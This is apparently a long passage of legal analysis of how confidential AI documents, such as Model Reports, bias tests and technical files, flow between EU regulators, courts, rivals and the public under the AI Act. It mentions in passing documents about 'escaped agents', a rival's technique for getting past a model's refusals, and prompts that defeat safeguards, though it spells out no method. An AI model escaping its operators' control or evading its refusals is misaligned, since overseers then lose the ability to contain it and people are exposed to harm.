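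The AI Office may not have the bias tests either, because a Model Report concentrates on systemic risks. If the inspector's request arrives on Wednesday 1 March 2028, the answer is due by Friday 31 March. If the AI Office spends five working days assessing the request and then gives the developer 15 working days to reply, the developer's deadline is 29 March. That leaves officials two working days to read the results and choose what to send, so they would do better to set the developer a shorter deadline.

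This route will have little use until the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, because an authority has little basis for seeking help to show that a hiring tool breaks rules that do not yet apply.

Article 75(3) does not require the AI Office to get the developer's consent before passing on its information, or even to notify it. But a developer with good reasons to object could try to rely on the *SEP* competition judgment to get a decision it can challenge in court. SEP had objected in advance, so a developer that fears a particular transfer should explain its objection when it submits the document.

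#### The Code's "supervisory tasks"

The wording in the European Commission's Code of Practice is broader. Signatories promise to answer requests that the AI Office makes on behalf of a national authority if the information is strictly necessary for that authority's "supervisory tasks". The Code gives high-risk systems built on another company's model as the main example, but the words "in particular" suggest that other tasks count too, such as checking whether a chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine.

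A voluntary code cannot give an authority new legal powers, and the Code refers to requests under Article 91 or Article 75(3). The broader wording still has some basis in the Act, because a national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's work. The Act does not specify whether the AI Office may then forward the answer. A signatory would find it hard to object, because it has promised to supply the information for that purpose.

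Meta and xAI could object more easily because neither has signed the transparency chapter, which contains this promise. For their models, a national authority would have a stronger case under Article 75(3).

The route can also affect how much detail an authority gets. Under the Code's Model Documentation Form, national authorities get only a range for a model's parameter count. Article 75(3) has no such limit, so the AI Office could send the exact figure if it were relevant to the investigation.

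#### Passing the information on

If the inspector in Madrid gives the AI Office her own test results in confidence, the AI Office must consult her authority before disclosing them to anyone else. Her authority can object but cannot veto the disclosure. For some systems that police, border or asylum authorities use, officials must also consult the authority using the system if disclosure would endanger public or national security. Article 78 does not mention the provider in these consultation rules.

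The rule requires consulting the *national* authority that supplied the information, but does not mention information supplied by the Commission. On a literal reading, Spanish authorities could share a passage from a Model Report with French authorities without first asking the AI Office. They ought to ask anyway, because they would still be bound by professional secrecy and EU members have a general duty to cooperate sincerely with the EU's institutions. The AI Office could avoid any doubt by attaching this condition to each document it sends.

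Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask a market surveillance authority for documentation it holds under the Act, if they need it for their work. For example, a Spanish equality body could ask Spain's authority for the bias tests without the developer's consent, but it would have to keep them confidential.

Sharing is more automatic for AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself. When the Office asks a provider for information, it sends a copy of the request to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. It must also forward relevant information from reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. If it appoints outside experts to help monitor a system, it shares the information they obtain with the relevant national authorities.

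An official who reads a document for one purpose may notice evidence of a different offence. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that when the Commission had collected information, national competition authorities could not use it as evidence in their own cases. They could, however, take it into account when deciding whether to open an investigation. If judges followed this approach under the AI Act, the inspector in Madrid could not use a Model Report as evidence in a consumer-protection case, but reading it might lead her to open one.

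### Other EU bodies, courts and prosecutors

The duty of secrecy covers everyone who helps apply the Act, but it does not give all of them a right to read confidential documents. The AI Board is told about the panel's requests but does not automatically receive the answers. The Advisory Forum includes company representatives, who could work for a provider's competitors, and the Act gives them no way to obtain a Model Report.

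Whether ENISA may read the documents is less clear, because it depends on why ENISA needs them. If the AI Office asks it to check whether a company's protection against theft is good enough, ENISA is helping to apply the Act, so the AI Office can probably share the relevant pages under professional secrecy. If ENISA wants the same pages for its own research on hacking, it should get the company's agreement, as it did for access to Mythos.

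Even with the company's consent, the Commission might not be allowed to share documents with its officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. The recital on sharing information between the two laws allows sharing with consent, but the binding article on AI systems makes no exception for consent. A company that wants both teams to use the same document can avoid the problem by sending it to each team separately.

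Article 78's confidentiality rules do not override duties under national criminal law to provide information, so a document could also reach a prosecutor or judge. In *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch judge investigating fraud at a fish market asked for the Commission's inspection reports. The Commission refused, but the Court of Justice held that it had to cooperate unless it could show compelling reasons not to, such as a threat to the EU's functioning. A judge investigating deaths linked to an AI model could make a similar request without the developer's consent.

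Article 78 also leaves authorities free to exchange warnings. If the AI Office learned from a report that thieves had stolen a model's weights, it could alert national authorities without waiting for an investigation to stall. It could normally do this without forwarding the whole report.

### Regulators outside the EU

Under Article 78, the Commission and EU countries may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU without the provider's consent. The exchange must be necessary, comply with any relevant international or trade agreements, and be covered by an arrangement with the regulator that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

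It is uncertain whether any arrangement now in force would cover a Model Report. The AI Office and Singapore signed an agreement in November 2024 to cooperate on AI safety, but it would qualify only if it also guaranteed adequate confidentiality. Article 78 does not require the parties to publish their arrangements, so a provider may have to ask the AI Office which foreign regulators qualify.

The EU's competition agreement with Switzerland could be a model for a suitable arrangement. Since 2014, the two sides have been able to exchange confidential documents without the companies' consent if both are investigating the same or related conduct. Where there is no such agreement, the Commission usually asks companies to sign a waiver. Many agree, because regulators who can talk to each other are less likely to demand contradictory changes. An AI developer facing questions in several countries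 might agree for the same reason.

The word "regulatory" could cause another problem, because the UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to do anything and so may not be a regulatory authority. An international monitoring body might not qualify either. Henna Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, and the EU has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, as Uuk reports. If either plan involved sharing companies' confidential reports, legislators might have to widen Article 78. For now, the simplest solution is for the developer to send its report directly to the UK institute.

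### Who may read a Model Report

The table below covers a report that a signatory has already given to the AI Office, along with related answers and test results. "Not needed" means the law allows access without the provider's consent.

| Reader | Legal basis | Time limit | Main safeguards | Provider's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | The Code, or a request under Article 91 | Until they no longer need it | Professional secrecy and cybersecurity | Given by signing the Code; not needed for a formal request |
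| Experts appointed to evaluate the model | Article 92 | Set by the Commission | Checks on independence and security | Not needed, but the provider can raise concerns |
| Scientific panel, for newly requested documents | Support from a third of members and the AI Office's approval | Decision within two weeks; limited reading period | Named readers, a declaration and secure access | Not needed |
| Scientific panel, for documents already on file | No express rule | None | Professional secrecy | Probably not needed; telling the provider would be a courtesy |
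| National authority with a stalled investigation | Article 75(3) | Answer within 30 days | Only relevant information | Not needed, but a provider with good reasons to object may get a decision it can challenge |
| National authority with another supervisory task | Article 91, supported by the Code | Set in the request | Only strictly necessary information | Given in advance by signatories to the transparency chapter |
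| ENISA, when it helps the AI Office enforce the Act | No specific rule | None | Professional secrecy | Probably not needed; asking first would be prudent |
| ENISA, for its own work | Agreement with the provider | As agreed | As agreed | Needed |
| Officials enforcing the Digital Services Act | Recital 32 of the 2026 amendment | None | Limits on use | Needed |
| Prosecutor or criminal court | Criminal law and the duty to cooperate | Set by the court or prosecutor | The Commission can refuse for compelling reasons | Not needed |
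| Foreign regulator with a confidentiality arrangement | Article 78(5) | Set by the arrangement | Adequate confidentiality | Not needed, though asking for a waiver is customary in competition cases |
| Foreign regulator without an arrangement, or a body that is not a regulator | Agreement with the provider | As agreed | As agreed | Needed |

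## When confidential documents may be shown to the accused company or the public

A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, known as the right of access to the file. Some of this evidence may belong to others. If the Commission accuses a developer of understating how dangerous its model is, the file might contain a rival's test results, a complaint from a start-up that builds on the model, and emails from an employee. The developer needs to read this material to respond to it, but the people who supplied it may have good reasons to keep it from the developer.

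In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), a competition case about vitamins, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use a document against a company if withholding it stops the company from defending itself effectively. If the Commission uses such a document anyway, judges disregard it and ask whether the remaining evidence still proves the breach.

Articles 7 to 9 of the European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 set out how officials must handle this conflict for general-purpose models. A separate regulation will cover the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft of it on 12 October and planned to adopt it by the end of the year. Under the draft, too, outside advisers would read the file on the company's behalf.

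### What the accused company may see

The company has no right to see the file until the Commission sends its preliminary findings, a provisional account of what the company did wrong. The company may therefore not know for months or years who has given evidence against it.

A company has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's findings. The first draft set the minimum at 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Officials may ignore late replies. The Commission gives access to the file only on request, and the regulation doesn't pause the deadline while the company's advisers read it, so a sensible company will ask for access on the day the findings arrive.

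The company's own staff see much less than its outside advisers:

| | The company's staff | Named outside advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Those that the preliminary findings mention | Everything on the file, apart from the authorities' internal papers |
| Redactions | Business secrets and other confidential information | None, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Conditions | Use only in this case or related AI Act proceedings | The same, plus a ban on telling the company what the documents contain |

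The advisers can be lawyers, economists or technical experts. The company has to name them in advance, and they cannot be its employees. The Commission decides how long they have access and whether they read the documents electronically or at its premises.

An adviser who takes a job with the accused company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and give an assurance that they no longer have the documents. Because the regulation doesn't forbid the move, it protects the documents better than the knowledge in them. An engineer who has studied a rival's training method is unlikely to forget it.

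Within a week of getting access, the advisers can ask the Commission to give the company a redacted version of a further document, or to admit another outside adviser. The Commission may agree only if this is indispensable to the company's defence. It first asks whoever supplied the document to consent, but it can overrule a refusal. If the full procedure would take disproportionate time or work, the Commission can give the company redacted documents instead of using outside advisers.

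The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. If a panel member wrote a note doubting the case, the company would normally not see it. The Commission may still disclose and use internal information that it needs to prove a breach. This is a little one-sided, because officials can disclose the notes that help their case and withhold the rest.

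#### When even the advisers may not read a document

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document, or part of one, from the outside advisers too. It must weigh the document's importance for the defence against the harm disclosure would probably cause the party that submitted it.

This test works well for trade secrets but badly for dangerous information. If a list of questions about a pathogen leaked, the company that wrote it might lose some money, but the public could face a biological attack. Read literally, the test counts only the company's loss. The Commission could probably rely instead on Article 78 of the Act, which protects public security and ranks above an implementing regulation. It could also let the advisers read the list only at its premises. That seems better than refusing access, since the accused company's defence may depend on whether the questions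 were good.

### Marking secrets and objecting to disclosure

Article 9 lets the Commission require anyone whose documents are on the file to identify the secrets in them and say who should not see each one. For example, a start-up might not mind another start-up reading its complaint but might want to keep it from the developer whose model it uses.

The Commission can also set a deadline for submitting the reasons for each confidentiality claim, a redacted version and a short description of each redacted item. A description such as "number of test questions on virus culture" lets the accused company judge whether it needs the figure, whereas "confidential business information" does not.

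If the supplier doesn't do this when asked, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets, and the accused company's own staff could then read all of it. The supplier would also lose its right to a warning, which applies only to information that someone has claimed as confidential, so it may learn of the disclosure only after it has happened.

The penalty applies only if the provider ignores the request; sending an unmarked document does not trigger it. It also has limits, because a working method of attack is still dangerous to circulate, and the testers named in a report keep their data protection rights even if their employer missed a deadline.

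The Commission can reject a claim of confidentiality, or decide that the need for disclosure outweighs it. It must then tell the supplier, which has one week to object. If the supplier objects, the Commission can still decide to disclose the documents, but it must give reasons and wait at least another week after notifying the supplier of that decision.

The second week gives the supplier time to ask the EU courts to stop the disclosure. This safeguard comes from *AKZO Chemie* (1986), in which the Court of Justice held that a company must have a chance to sue before the Commission discloses its documents. The Commission had already given AKZO's documents to a small competitor that had complained about AKZO's prices, and the Court annulled the Commission's decision. One week is still very little time to find a Brussels lawyer and prepare an application, particularly for a company in California,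 so a supplier would do well to write down its reasons for secrecy when it submits the document.

### Should a provider still volunteer documents?

Under Article 9(2), anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a case agrees that the Commission may give access to them under Article 8. The supplier mainly loses the chance to set its own terms, since it can still mark its secrets, the rules on outside advisers still apply, and the Commission can also give access to documents it obtained by compulsion. A cover letter marked "for AI Office staff only" probably wouldn't keep a document from the accused company's lawyers.

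It is unclear whether this rule covers a Model Report that a company submitted under the Code. Article 9(2) applies to documents the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings" it has opened, and companies usually submit Model Reports long before any proceedings. The Commission could argue that it holds the report for those proceedings once it adds it to the file, and that signing the Code was voluntary. The narrower reading, which excludes such reports, fits the word "obtained" better. But a provider that won on this point would gain little, because outside advisers may read everything on the file anyway.

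Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents about escaped agents. The same doubt applies to these documents because the Commission had not opened proceedings against either company when it received them.

A provider has little reason to withhold documents about its own model, because in a case against the provider, it would only be shown its own papers. The risk arises when officials use the documents in a case against another company, which may then be allowed to see them. For instance, officials might cite one provider's thorough tests to show that a competitor could have done more. A provider can reduce this risk by marking its secrets from the start and putting the most dangerous material in a separate attachment.

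Rivals and outside laboratories risk more from disclosure. Article 91 doesn't clearly let the Commission demand one company's findings about another company's model, so officials depend on voluntary sharing. Article 9(2) is therefore hardest on the people whose help the Commission can't compel. A laboratory should also check its contracts before it volunteers anything, because it can't agree to disclosure on behalf of a client whose secrets are in the same report.

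### Company A's test results in a case against Company B

Suppose Company B writes in its Model Report that its model correctly answered 20% of questions about a dangerous laboratory procedure. Company A, a competitor, tests B's public model on its own private set of 200 questions about that procedure, and the model gets 124 right, or 62%. In May 2027 the Commission opens proceedings against B for failing to evaluate its model properly. On 7 June A voluntarily gives the Commission its results.

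The Commission tells A that B may get access and asks it to mark its secrets by 21 June. A marks every page, including the figure of 62%. Officials can't make their case without that figure, so they reject this part of the claim:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday 1 July | The Commission tells A that it intends to disclose the figure |
| Thursday 8 July | A objects, on the last day that is clearly safe |
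| Thursday 15 July | The Commission notifies A of a reasoned decision |
| Friday 23 July | Earliest disclosure under that decision, unless a court stops it |
| Monday 2 August | B receives the preliminary findings and asks for access |
| Monday 23 August | Earliest deadline the Commission can set for B's reply |

A could go to court in the week after 15 July, but it would probably lose, because the score of B's public model is hardly A's secret. A would have done better to leave the figure unmarked and concentrate on the passages that matter to it:

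| What A's document contains | Can B's staff read it? | Can B's outside advisers read it? |
|---|---|---|
| B's score, the scoring rules and the version of B's model that A tested | Yes | Yes |
| The 200 questions | No | Yes, perhaps only at the Commission's premises |
| A's technique for getting past the model's refusals | No | Yes |
| Scores of A's own unreleased model | No | Perhaps not, since B hardly needs them |

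Suppose B's technical adviser reads the questions and finds that 90 of them cover steps any undergraduate textbook explains. B's model answered all 90 correctly, but only 34 of the other 110, or 31%. That is still above the 20% that B reported, but the gap is much smaller, and B can argue that different questions account for it. B can make this argument only because its adviser saw the unredacted version.

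The engineers who built B's model are the people most likely to spot a mistake in A's test, but this arrangement bars them from seeing the questions. The adviser can ask them how the model behaves in general, but cannot reveal what A asked. B therefore needs an expert who knows its model very well but has never been on its staff, and there may not be many.

### Protecting people who give evidence

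A company that gives the AI Office information may care more about keeping its identity confidential than about protecting its trade secrets. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream companies, in addition to its whistleblower channel. A start-up whose only product runs on a developer's model takes a considerable risk if it uses one of these channels to report that developer.

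Uuk (2026) raised this problem in April in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute. The developer could retaliate by giving the start-up worse access to the model, charging it more or cutting it off. Fear of this could keep companies from complaining. Uuk recommended that the regulation treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default, with the same protection as business secrets, and that the Commission reveal it only by a reasoned decision that weighs the interests at stake.

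The final regulation, which the Commission adopted in July, contains no such rule. A complainant can still argue that its name is "other confidential information" under Article 9. *BPB Industries* (1995) is a good precedent, because the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could withhold letters from customers on the grounds that a dominant company might retaliate against those customers. But the complainant has to make this argument itself and in time, whereas Uuk's rule would have protected it automatically.

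Even if the Commission accepts the argument, B's outside advisers may read the complaint with the name in it. They are not allowed to pass the name on, but B could sometimes guess it. If only one customer uses a model to translate patents, a complaint about errors in patent translation identifies that customer. To prevent this, the Commission would have to redact the details as well, but if it redacted too much, B couldn't tell what it was accused of.

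Employees are somewhat better protected, because Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. That law mainly covers people who learn of a breach through their work, so it may not protect a business that buys access to a model.

In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the rules on access to the file in the draft for AI systems, but again asked for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. The Commission could still add this to the rules for systems, though it would be odd if people who complain about a chatbot were then better protected than people who complain about the model inside it.

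### When a member of the public asks

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, a right to request documents that the Commission holds. This includes documents that others have sent to the Commission, so anyone with this right can ask for a Model Report.

The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer an access request. Unless it is clear whether the document should be released, the Commission must consult the company that wrote it, but the company has no veto. If the Commission refuses access, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and after that can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, or go to the General Court.

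A document released to one applicant is in practice available to everyone, with no terms of disclosure and no named advisers. The regulation therefore has exceptions, and they apply quite differently to different parts of a Model Report:

| Part of the report | Most likely exception | Can a public interest in disclosure override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Public security | No |
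| Names of testers | Privacy | No |
| Plans for the next six months | Commercial interests | Yes |
| Test results under investigation | Purpose of investigations | Yes |
| Conclusions already in the published summary | Probably none | Not needed |

The Commission has to release any parts of a document that no exception covers. An applicant who relies on an overriding public interest should give specific reasons, because EU judges rarely accept a general appeal to transparency. A parent whose child died after using a chatbot would have a stronger claim to the developer's test results than a researcher who thinks AI companies should be more open, but even the parent's claim might fail while an investigation is under way.

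#### Presumptions of secrecy

The Commission normally has to examine each document before refusing access to it. For some kinds of file, the courts let it presume that disclosure would do harm and refuse access to the whole file. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* traces this practice to two judgments of the Court of Justice, *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* on State aid and *Agrofert* on mergers. The applicant can try to rebut the presumption, as *Huhtamaki v Commission* (2022) confirms for State aid files, but must do so without seeing the documents.

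In the State aid case, the Court reasoned that a public request would have let people get around the State aid rules, which gave them no right to see the file. This reasoning suits AI Act cases, because Company B's own staff aren't allowed to read Company A's 200 questions, and it would be absurd if B could get them through a public request. The courts would therefore probably accept a presumption against disclosing the file of an open AI Act case. The presumption could last a long time, since in *EnBW* (2014), a cartel case, the Court accepted that an investigation isn't over while a court challenge is pending.

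In December 2024 the Commission adopted internal rules listing the files it presumes to be secret. The list includes procedures under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. An internal briefing described the list as codifying existing case law. Privacy International, a campaign group whose requests for merger documents the Commission had refused, objects that no court had approved a presumption for either law. This objection seems fair. If the Commission extended the presumption to those two laws by analogy, it may do the same with the AI Act.

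The EU General Court's *Case T‑433/24* (2026) concerned a request by a lawyer for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, for internal documents about the company's designation under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission refused to release any of the 15 documents, partly because disclosure could make it harder to collect very sensitive commercial information in a climate of trust. The court found that the Commission had explained its refusal adequately, which is an easier test to meet than showing that the refusal was correct. The AI Office could make the same argument fairly persuasively, because it relies heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

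#### X's risk report and what it means for Model Reports

No request for a Model Report, or answer to one, seems to have been published. The closest case concerns X, the social media platform, which must assess its risks every year under the Digital Services Act. A journalist asked the Commission for X's 2023 risk report. The Commission refused without assessing whether the report could be released, because it presumed that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and an investigation into the company.

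The European Ombudsman found that this was maladministration and recommended that the Commission assess the report individually, aiming to give the widest possible access. By then X had published a redacted version. According to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, the recommendation also covered the passages X had removed, and the Commission would have to explain any it kept secret. The Commission did not follow the recommendation, and the European Ombudsman (2026) expressed regret about this when she closed the inquiry. Her findings don't bind the Commission, so the journalist could not use them to force it to assess the report.

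The case only partly helps someone who wants access to a Model Report. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their risk reports with confidential passages removed, which makes it hard to presume that the whole report is secret. The Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for publishing only a summary of a Model Report, and only where necessary. A developer can reasonably argue that it handed over the unredacted version on the understanding that the public would not see it.

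A company writes a Model Report because it is releasing a model, not because anyone is investigating it. If no investigation is open, the reasons for presuming that an investigation file is confidential don't apply. The Commission would then have to justify withholding the report to protect commercial interests, and the EU courts have already rejected a drug company's claim to blanket secrecy for a clinical trial report. The Commission would most likely have to review the Model Report page by page and give the applicant a heavily redacted copy, perhaps not much more informative than the company's own summary.

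Even that copy could be useful, because the company decides what goes into its summary, while the Commission would decide what to black out of the report and would have to give reasons that a court can check. If the company left a test out of its summary only because the result was embarrassing, the Commission would have trouble finding an exception that allowed it to black out the same test in the report.

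The AI Office's own test results raise the same problem. Uuk recommended that the Commission publish a summary of its findings after each model evaluation, leaving out trade secrets but giving enough detail for the public to understand the outcome. He also wanted civil society groups and independent researchers to have a formal way to submit evidence during a case, as interested third parties can in competition cases. The final regulation includes neither proposal. The Commission can still publish a summary, but if it doesn't, anyone who wants to know how a model performed will have to file a request and argue about the exceptions.

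## The technical files of high-risk AI systems

The AI Act itself requires a technical file for a high-risk AI system and lists what the file must contain. The file therefore has a firmer basis than most of what officials read about general-purpose models, which they receive because the developer signed the Code of Practice.

The hiring tool that the inspector in Madrid suspects of bias is a high-risk AI system. Suppose a Spanish start-up built it on another company's model and put it on sale on 10 January 2028. The tool reads CVs, scores each applicant and recommends the top tenth for an interview. The amended *Article 11*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires the start-up to complete the technical file before the tool goes on sale and keep it up to date. The file must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human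 oversight.

### What the file contains

The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. For the hiring tool, they would look roughly like this:

| Part of the file | What the start-up would include |
|---|---|
| General description | The tool's purpose and versions, what recruiters see on screen, and their instructions |
| Development | How the start-up adapted the other company's model, where the training CVs came from and who labelled them |
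| Testing | How it measured accuracy and discrimination, with test logs and reports |
| Cybersecurity | How it protects the tool against attacks |
| Limits and oversight | Accuracy for particular groups, such as women, and how recruiters can catch mistakes |
| Risk management | Which harms it foresaw and what it did about them |
| Changes | What it altered in each version |
| Standards and declaration | The technical standards it followed and its signed declaration that the tool complies |
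| Monitoring | How it will check the tool's performance after sale |

The start-up must also give the reasons and assumptions behind its main design choices and explain why its performance measures suit the tool. If it measured accuracy by how often the tool agreed with past recruiters, it would have to defend that choice, and the inspector could object that the recruiters may have been biased. Martino Lena complained that developers of models need not reveal such choices, but the law already requires such disclosure for high-risk systems.

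The person responsible must date and sign each test report, so the inspector knows whom to ask about it.

Small companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-cap" companies. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Certifiers must accept the form, but Article 11 doesn't require inspectors to do so, and they can presumably still ask for the full test reports.

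### When a hiring tool needs no file

Inspectors have had their powers over AI systems since 2 August 2026, 16 months before the first technical files are due. They can already investigate prohibited practices, such as using a tool that claims to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, but they can't demand an Annex IV file for an ordinary hiring tool until December 2027.

Some tools will need no file even after the deadline. Under a recital in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed text of the amendment, one sale before the deadline exempts later copies of the same system, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption may not last long in practice, because developers regularly retire old models, and a start-up that had to move its tool to a new model would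 probably change the tool's design significantly.

A provider can also argue that its tool is not high-risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. The exception doesn't cover tools that score people, because the Act always treats profiling in a listed use as high-risk. A provider that relies on the exception must write down its assessment before sale, and national authorities can request it. The amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the entry in the EU's database of such systems, so the inspector now has to request the assessment to learn those reasons.

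### Keeping the file and handing it over

Under *Article 18* (activeMind.legal), the start-up must keep the file, its quality-management documents and its declaration of conformity for ten years after the tool goes on the market, until 10 January 2038. Many start-ups won't survive that long. Each member state must set rules for keeping the documents available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes, so the inspector's chances of finding an old file may depend on the country.

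The ten-year rule doesn't cover the tool's logs or the training data. Providers must normally keep logs for at least six months, so if an applicant complains eight months after a rejection, the record of her score may be gone. Data protection law may also require the start-up to delete the CVs it used for training, which would leave the inspector with only a description of the data.

To get the technical file for a start-up's high-risk AI system, a Spanish regulator sends the start-up a reasoned request. *Article 21* of the AI Act requires the start-up to supply everything needed to show that the system complies, in a language Spain has specified. The regulator can also ask for logs, but only those under the start-up's control. If an employer runs the system on its own servers, the regulator may have to ask the employer for the logs.

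A regulator can't judge whether an AI tool complies from favourable evidence alone, so the technical file should also include unfavourable evidence, such as an engineer's email doubting the tool's fairness. A start-up might claim that it could leave out such an email because the email does nothing to "demonstrate" compliance. Even then, the regulator has broader powers under Article 74.

### Who checks the file before sale

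A start-up that makes a hiring tool checks its own technical file and signs the declaration of conformity itself, so nobody outside the company has to read the file before the tool goes on sale. Notified bodies, the mostly private organisations that certify products under EU law, check some high-risk systems before sale, but among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require such a check. The first outsider to read the hiring tool's file may be an inspector following up a complaint years later.

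If the start-up made AI software for a medical scanner, it might need a certificate from a notified body. Under Annex VII, the notified body would read the documentation, have full access to the datasets where necessary, and run its own tests if the provider's were unconvincing. As a last resort, it could ask for the trained model, including its parameters. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, so in a sense it consents to this access, but it can't sell the product without the certificate. Notified bodies must follow the same confidentiality rules as the authorities.

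A transitional rule lets bodies that already certify such products assess the AI in them, but they must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 27 January 2028. A recital suggests that the transitional power ends on that date, while the article sets only a deadline for applying. The article's version makes more sense, because the duties for these products begin six months later.

When the AI Office supervises a system that needs a certificate, the Commission is responsible for checking it but must entrust the check to a notified body (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75 AI Act*). The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, so the AI Office could presumably see the technical file before the system goes on sale.

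### From documents to source code

Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. Suppose a rejected applicant complains about a start-up's CV-screening tool, and an inspector opens the technical file. The inspector reads that the start-up tested the tool on 4,000 CVs and that it recommended 10.1% of the men and 9.5% of the women, a gap that looks harmless.

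Under Article 74 of the AI Act, providers must give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need them for their work. An inspector checking a start-up's CV-screening tool can use remote access, so the CVs need not leave the start-up's servers. She might find that only 400 of the 4,000 test CVs came from women, and that the tool recommended 38 of those 400, or 9.5%. With so few CVs, the true rate for women could easily be 7% or 12%.

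She then runs her own test with 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name. The tool recommends 11.6% of the applicants with men's names (232) and 8.4% of those with women's names (168). EU product law lets inspectors buy samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. She could therefore pose as an employer to keep the start-up from adjusting the tool for her test.

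To see the source code, she needs a reasoned request and has to meet two conditions:

- the code is necessary to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems
- tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents are exhausted or have proved insufficient

If her test already proves that the tool treats women worse, she will struggle to show that she also needs the code. She has a better case if the start-up says it has added a correction for bias and her tests can't show whether the correction runs on every CV or only on those that look like test cases.

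The inspector may not learn much from the start-up's own code, which may do little more than send CVs to the model and sort the replies. In a hiring tool like this, most of what determines a score is in the model's weights. Article 74 mentions source code but not weights, whereas the rules for notified bodies expressly mention the trained model. A private certifier could therefore see more of the AI in a medical scanner than a public inspector could see of the AI in the hiring tool. The inspector could argue that EU product law entitles her to the weights because it lets authorities demand access to embedded software, but that law doesn't specifically mention weights.

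Each year, market surveillance authorities must also report to the Commission and to national competition authorities anything they learn that might matter for competition law. If the file showed that the model's developer had forbidden the start-up to use rival models, for example, she might have to report it.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

A Spanish equality body may want the same evidence to help the rejected applicant. Under the Act's 2024 text, such bodies could request documentation themselves and only had to inform the market surveillance authority (reproduced in Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2024, *Article 77 Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights*). Since July 2026, they have had to make their requests through that authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 77*). If the authority doesn't have a document, it must, where necessary, get it from the provider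 or the employer without undue delay.

This change lets the equality body ask for "any information or documentation", and Article 77 no longer limits its requests to the high-risk uses in Annex III. The body also keeps any power it has under other laws to question companies directly. But under the AI Act it now depends on how quickly another authority works, and the article doesn't specify a number of days. An overworked inspector at that authority might leave the request until she has finished her own case.

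If the documents don't show whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. This test could be more useful to the rejected applicant than the file, since the start-up's own test looked reassuring.

### When the AI Office supervises the tool

Which authority supervises a hiring tool can depend on which company sells it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Office supervise systems whose provider also made the underlying model, a change the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described as a further centralisation. The final law extended this to systems whose provider belongs to the same group of companies as the model's maker, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

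| Who provides or uses the hiring tool | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A start-up, on another company's model | National authority |
| The model's developer, or another company in its group | AI Office |
| A very large platform that builds the tool into its service, such as LinkedIn | AI Office |
| An employer that uses the tool and has no corporate link to the provider | National authority |

If the model's developer bought the start-up in 2029, supervision would move from Madrid to Brussels, even if the tool stayed the same. The Act requires the authorities to cooperate, but it has no specific rule on what happens to an unfinished investigation or its documents.

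For a tool inside a very large platform, the AI Office should, according to a recital, start with the platform's risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. But it might need the platform's permission to use any unpublished parts of these documents, because of the consent rule for sharing information between that law and the AI Act.

#### Its powers over systems and models

Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority and adds several more. Its powers over models are narrower in most respects:

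| | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that a provider may ignore | Yes | Apparently not |
| Binding demands for documents | Yes, by decision | Yes, under Article 91 |
| Daily penalties for not answering | Yes | Apparently not |
| Orders to keep documents | Yes | No express power |
| Inspections of offices | Yes | No express power |
| Oral questions to staff | Yes, during an inspection | Only if the provider agrees |
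| Source code | If other checks are exhausted or insufficient | Through an evaluation under Article 92 |

The daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, which would soon exceed the value of keeping most documents secret. The AI Office can also make a provider that broke the rules pay the full cost of the investigation.

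The order to keep documents could matter most for a hiring tool, because it can preserve the logs and training data that the ten-year rule leaves out. It works only if officials issue it before the provider deletes those records.

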